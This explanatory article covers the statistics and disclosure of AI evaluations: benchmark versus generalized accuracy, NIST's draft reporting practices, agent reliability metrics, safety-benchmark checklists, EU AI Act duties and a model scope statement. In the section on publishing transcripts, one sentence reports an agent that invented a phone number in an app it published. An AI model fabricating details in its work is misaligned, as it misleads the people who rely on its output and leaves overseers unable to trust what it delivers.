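If a model answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly, readers usually assume that it would do about as well on other questions of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all the similar questions that could have been in it.

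The estimates of the two are often nearly the same, but their uncertainty differs. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so let *p*<sub>*i*</sub> be its chance of answering question *i* correctly. Suppose testers ask each of *n* questions *k* times. If the runs are independent, the squared standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: *W* / (*nk*)

generalized accuracy: *V* / *n* + *W* / (*nk*)

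Here *W* is the average of *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>), which measures how inconsistent the model is on the same question, and *V* is the variance of *p*<sub>*i*</sub> across questions. Repeating the questions reduces only the terms with *W*. The term with *V* comes from which questions happened to be in the benchmark, and only adding more questions can reduce it.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and a model always gets 140 right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 40 right half the time. Its accuracy is 80%, with *W* = 0.05 and *V* = 0.11. The table gives the 95% margins of error in percentage points.

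| Runs of each question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.1 | ±5.5 |
| 10 | ±1.0 | ±4.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±4.6 |

With 2,000 such questions, a single run would bring the margin for generalized accuracy down to ±1.8 points.

Evaluators often divide the standard deviation of the results by √*n*. This gives ±5.5 points after one run in the example, which is right for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes the same pattern in results from 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Two models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer would then know which model did better on those questions without knowing which would do better on new ones.

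Reporting which accuracy a margin refers to costs almost nothing. The drawback for a developer is that the wider margin leaves fewer clear winners.

### Estimating how hard each question is

Keller and colleagues also estimate generalized accuracy with a *generalized linear mixed model*, a statistical method that other fields use widely. In a simple version, the chance *P* that model *m* answers question *i* correctly follows

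log [*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *a*<sub>*m*</sub> − *d*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *a*<sub>*m*</sub> is the model's ability and *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 2 and a 27% chance at difficulty 3.

The method treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and finds the values that best fit the answers, so a question that most models miss gets a high difficulty. Averaging a model's chance of success over the whole curve gives its generalized accuracy. The resulting margins were narrower than those from simple averages, but they depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the curve, only some of which evaluators can check against the data.

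On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide, because questions labelled as expert level had about the same median difficulty as those labelled as hard for undergraduates. A developer who advertises success on "expert-level" questions may therefore be describing what people find hard, or what the writers thought people would find hard.

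The method can also separate two kinds of inconsistency. A group of the models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests. One task has questions about small tables of data, and the other is to judge whether a logical argument is valid. The models were more consistent when they repeated a table question than when they repeated a logic question, but their success varied more from one table question to another. A user could therefore more easily learn which table questions to avoid, whereas running a logic question again might well produce a different answer. The average doesn't show this difference, and finding it takes repeated runs and some statistical expertise.

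### "Similar questions" are a reference set too

Generalized accuracy extends a result to a larger reference set, but some questions still fall outside that set. Nobody has a list of all the "similar questions", so in practice the benchmark writers' habits determine what counts as similar. If every question on a multiple-choice test lists the right answer, the generalized accuracy covers only questions that list it too. It doesn't measure accuracy on the altered questions that leave it out, which GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini often got wrong.

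Adding questions doesn't solve this problem if they all come from the same source. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 results from 54 models on 1,117 tasks in nine benchmarks. Its statistical analysis includes a separate term for each model's performance on each benchmark, because these differences can change a ranking even if the models' average abilities stay the same. Suppose a model's accuracy varies between science benchmarks with a standard deviation of five points. Testing it on only one of them, even with unlimited questions, would leave a margin of error of about ten points in the estimate of its average accuracy across all of them.

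The same choice arises for other parts of a test. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) examines three language models that grade how appropriately language learners phrase their replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of the grades was 0.93 if the three models represented capable models in general, and 0.98 if the claim covered only those three. A report can use the higher figure if it makes clear that the figure supports only the narrower claim.

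Statistics can't determine how far a result extends beyond questions like those tested. NIST's list of open questions in AI measurement includes whether current evaluations generalize to other domains and real-world settings.

### What NIST asks evaluators to disclose

NIST had proposed broader reporting practices a few weeks earlier in a draft called NIST AI 800-2. The practices cover automated tests of language models and agents, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. NIST's announcement of 30 January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes them as preliminary and voluntary.

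*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, reviews the draft's practices one by one. NIST asks evaluators to document test settings, quantify uncertainty and qualify the claims they draw from the results. It also asks them to consider publishing results for individual questions alongside the overall score, and treats the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. NIST warns that the statistics may not account for prompt format or the conditions in which a task ran.

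Publishing results for individual questions reveals weak spots that a good average can hide, such as one text detector's poor score on research abstracts despite its 99.3% average. Publishing transcripts lets readers check whether an agent that passed did the job properly. Without the logs, nobody would have known that the agent that published an iPhone app had invented a phone number. The drawbacks are that developers may train later models on the published questions, and that someone has to read the transcripts.

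PYMNTS reports in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* that NIST's July 2026 testing programme keeps test data secret from developers so that it can't leak into training. This prevents readers from mistaking memorised answers for skill, but outsiders can't inspect the questions to judge what the score covers. A detailed description of where the questions came from, with a few retired examples, would give outsiders some of that information.

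NIST does not appear to have finalised the January draft. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) still linked to the initial public version, and NIST's news list in early December showed no final version. NIST has meanwhile moved on to other subjects, opening a separate draft for comment in November with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" stands for super intelligence).

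The international network, whose members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, advises outside evaluators to define what they are measuring before they run a test, state the test's scope and acknowledge what it excludes. Deciding this in advance makes it harder to choose a flattering description after seeing the score. However, the network excluded the interpretation of results from its guidance, so evaluators get little help with the step at which people tend to drop the qualifications from a result.

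A customer can also run its own test. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. Customers then don't have to rely on a vendor's general score for a particular job, but each has to pay for its own testing.

### Reliability over repeated runs

The Princeton researchers supported NIST's draft but thought it concentrated too much on capability. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Their twelve metrics cover four aspects of reliability:

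- *Consistency* is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness* is whether it copes with technical faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- *Predictability* is whether its confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- *Safety* is whether it keeps to set limits, and how serious the consequences are when it doesn't.

Suppose two agents each complete 70% of tasks. The first always succeeds on the same 70% and always fails on the rest, while the second has a 70% chance on every task. If each agent tries every task five times, as in the Princeton tests, the first succeeds all five times on 70% of tasks and the second on only 17% (0.7<sup>5</sup>). A company could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but couldn't rely on the second for any task.

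Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally. Agents often handled real technical faults well but failed when someone reworded the request. The researchers call the findings preliminary because they used a limited set of benchmarks, and newer models may do better.

Some researchers want evaluators to report a score for each aspect of an agent's performance and to say whether a person will check its work. An accuracy of 90% may be enough for an assistant but not for an agent that acts alone. Running each task five times costs roughly five times as much as running it once, and the extra metrics also need a cleaner benchmark. In a test of customer service agents, mistakes in the answer key made agents that were confident and right look overconfident. Removing tasks with known grading errors improved predictability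 scores for almost every agent.

### A checklist for safety benchmarks

Yu and colleagues drew ten recommendations and a design checklist from their January 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks. The first recommendation is to include a section on known blind spots that states which risks a benchmark covers, which it excludes and what it assumes about use. Only 34% of the benchmarks specified this information, while 94% acknowledged uncertainty, usually in a disclaimer. A customer who reads a general warning that no test guarantees safety still can't tell whether the benchmark included long conversations.

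Other recommendations are that designers call a failure rate an "observed frequency" rather than a probability, justify any severity scale, and record the exact versions of the model and the grader. Only 14 of the 36 benchmarks that distinguished levels of harm gave a principled reason for the levels.

Yu and colleagues applied the checklist to AIR 2024, a benchmark based on eight government regulations and 16 company policies. It does well on coverage, because its designers compared it with three alternatives, the broadest of which covered only 71% of the risk categories at the third level of AIR 2024's classification. But it tests only single exchanges, and its designers don't say which risks might arise outside the regulations and policies. They also report an 89% refusal rate without a confidence interval, which would show how much the rate might vary with other prompts of the same kind.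 From a list of blind spots, readers would also learn that users may do things the benchmark doesn't test.

Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. This makes sense for the chance of failure on a harmful request, if real requests are harder to handle than the test prompts. It doesn't hold for the failure rate over all requests, which their own estimates from real chatbot conversations show can be far lower than the benchmark's because most people never ask for anything harmful.

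Listing blind spots takes less work than building a benchmark, but outside researchers seldom have the data to find out how often each risk arises in use. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons. They want developers to explain both what they tested and how the results informed their decisions.

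### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act will make some of this disclosure compulsory for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education and policing, and some built into regulated products. Article 15 requires providers to design these systems for an appropriate level of accuracy and to declare that level, with the metrics used, in the instructions.

The European Commission's *Article 13* also requires the instructions to state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy that providers have tested and customers can expect, and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that accuracy. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists further items, including the kind of input data the system takes, its expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs.

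These duties should stop customers from assuming that an accuracy figure holds in all conditions. A company selling a face-search system can easily foresee that the person in a picture may not be in the database, so it should have to mention this. But neither article prescribes a test with outside inputs. A provider might try to comply with a closed-world figure and a vague sentence about unfamiliar faces, and regulators or courts would have to decide whether that was enough. The instructions also go to the organisation using the system, so a person who is wrongly identified may never see them.

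The duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but on 24 July the EU published an amending law that postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives both dates, and AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that the earlier one applies to Annex III uses.

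### Seven items for a scope statement

A *scope statement* is the part of a report that lists the inputs, users and conditions a result covers. The following version combines the practices above with those from particular fields. Face-recognition testers report misses and false matches at the same threshold, and r-precision makes the assumed base rate explicit. The Workado order requires the company to keep a record of why its test data suit the expected use, and a scope statement makes that kind of information public.

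| Item | What to state | Misreading it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set | Where the known test inputs came from | The result covers inputs of every kind | Very little, since testers already know this |
| Share of outside inputs tested | How many there were, and of what kind | A closed-world result is an open-world one | Collecting and labelling them |
| Behaviour on outside inputs | How often the system rejected them, apart from its accuracy on known inputs | An accurate system also rejects well | A second number, often less flattering |
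| Threshold | The setting that produced both figures | The best recall and the lowest false-positive rate are available together | Retesting if a customer changes the setting |
| Assumed base rate | The expected share in use, and the precision at that share | A low false-positive rate means that most flags are right | Estimating the share, or giving several |
| Known exclusions | Groups and conditions missing from the test | The system copes with anything not mentioned | Attackers may learn where it is weak |
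| Expiry date | The last date of validity, and changes that end it sooner | An old result covers a new version or use | Regular retesting |

Some of these items don't fit every test. A score from a task pool has no threshold for rejecting tasks, and nobody can draw a fair sample of all the tasks outside the pool. In that case the developer can write "not applicable" or "none tested". "None tested" is still useful, because readers then know that the score contains no information about other tasks.

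A report needs to describe the outside inputs in a test as well as give their percentage, because some are much easier to reject than others. Testers choose that percentage, so readers shouldn't confuse it with the share that will turn up in use.

### Rewriting "98% accurate"

Suppose the company with the photograph program advertises it to railway stations as "98% accurate". The figure comes from 10,000 photographs of people on file, and the program had to name someone each time. The company now lets the program reject faces, runs the same photographs again and adds 2,000 of strangers. With invented results, its scope statement might read:

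- **Reference set:** 5,000 adults on file, photographed indoors in daylight. The test used 10,000 new photographs of them.
- **Share of outside inputs tested:** 17% (2,000 photographs of adults who are not on file, taken by the same cameras).
- **Behaviour on outside inputs:** The program wrongly named someone in 10% of the photographs of strangers. For people on file, it gave the right name in 95% of photographs, a wrong name in 1% and no name in 4%.
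- **Threshold:** 0.80 for all these figures.
- **Assumed base rate:** One face in ten belongs to someone on file. At that rate, 51% of the names the program gives are right.
- **Known exclusions:** Children, photographs taken at night, and close relatives of people on file.
- **Expiry date:** 1 December 2027, or earlier if the program, threshold or cameras change, or if the file grows beyond 5,000 people.

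The 51% comes from 1,000 faces at the station. Of the 100 people on file, the program names 95 correctly and one wrongly. It also names 90 of the 900 strangers, so 95 of the 186 names it gives are right. At a staff entrance where 99% of faces are on file, almost 99% of the names it gives would be right. The statement limits the size of the file because a larger file produces more false matches.

The company replaces one simple number with several less impressive ones. It may then lose sales to a less open competitor that still advertises "98% accurate", which is a good reason for regulators or large buyers to require the same items from every company.

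A full statement won't fit in an advertisement, but a shorter version could read, "Names 95% of people on file correctly, and wrongly names one stranger in ten." This includes both *A* and *B* but omits the base rate, so a station manager would still have to work out how many of the names will be wrong.

### Whether readers take notice

The case for these practices rests mainly on arguments about what readers need to know, and much less on experiments showing that readers draw better conclusions. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople, scientists and language models differ in how they interpret generic claims, which are broad statements without a word such as "some" or "most". In judgements of how widely a claim applied, differences between individuals accounted for about 24% of the variation that the study's main factors left unexplained. Some readers may therefore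 take a claim more broadly than its author meant it. But the study is about scientific wording and doesn't establish that a scope statement would correct the misreading.

There is better evidence that conditions get lost when people repeat a result, as happened with the 53% figure for Workado's detector and METR's finding about Anthropic. People who see only the headline don't see the conditions in the original report, so putting the condition in the same sentence as the number may matter more than writing a longer statement.

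Researchers could test this with the railway example by showing some station managers the words "98% accurate", others the one-sentence version, and the rest the full statement. They would tell every manager that one passer-by in ten is on file, then ask how many of the next 100 names from the program would be right. The correct answer is about 51. If managers who read the full statement still said 98, the statement would have failed.
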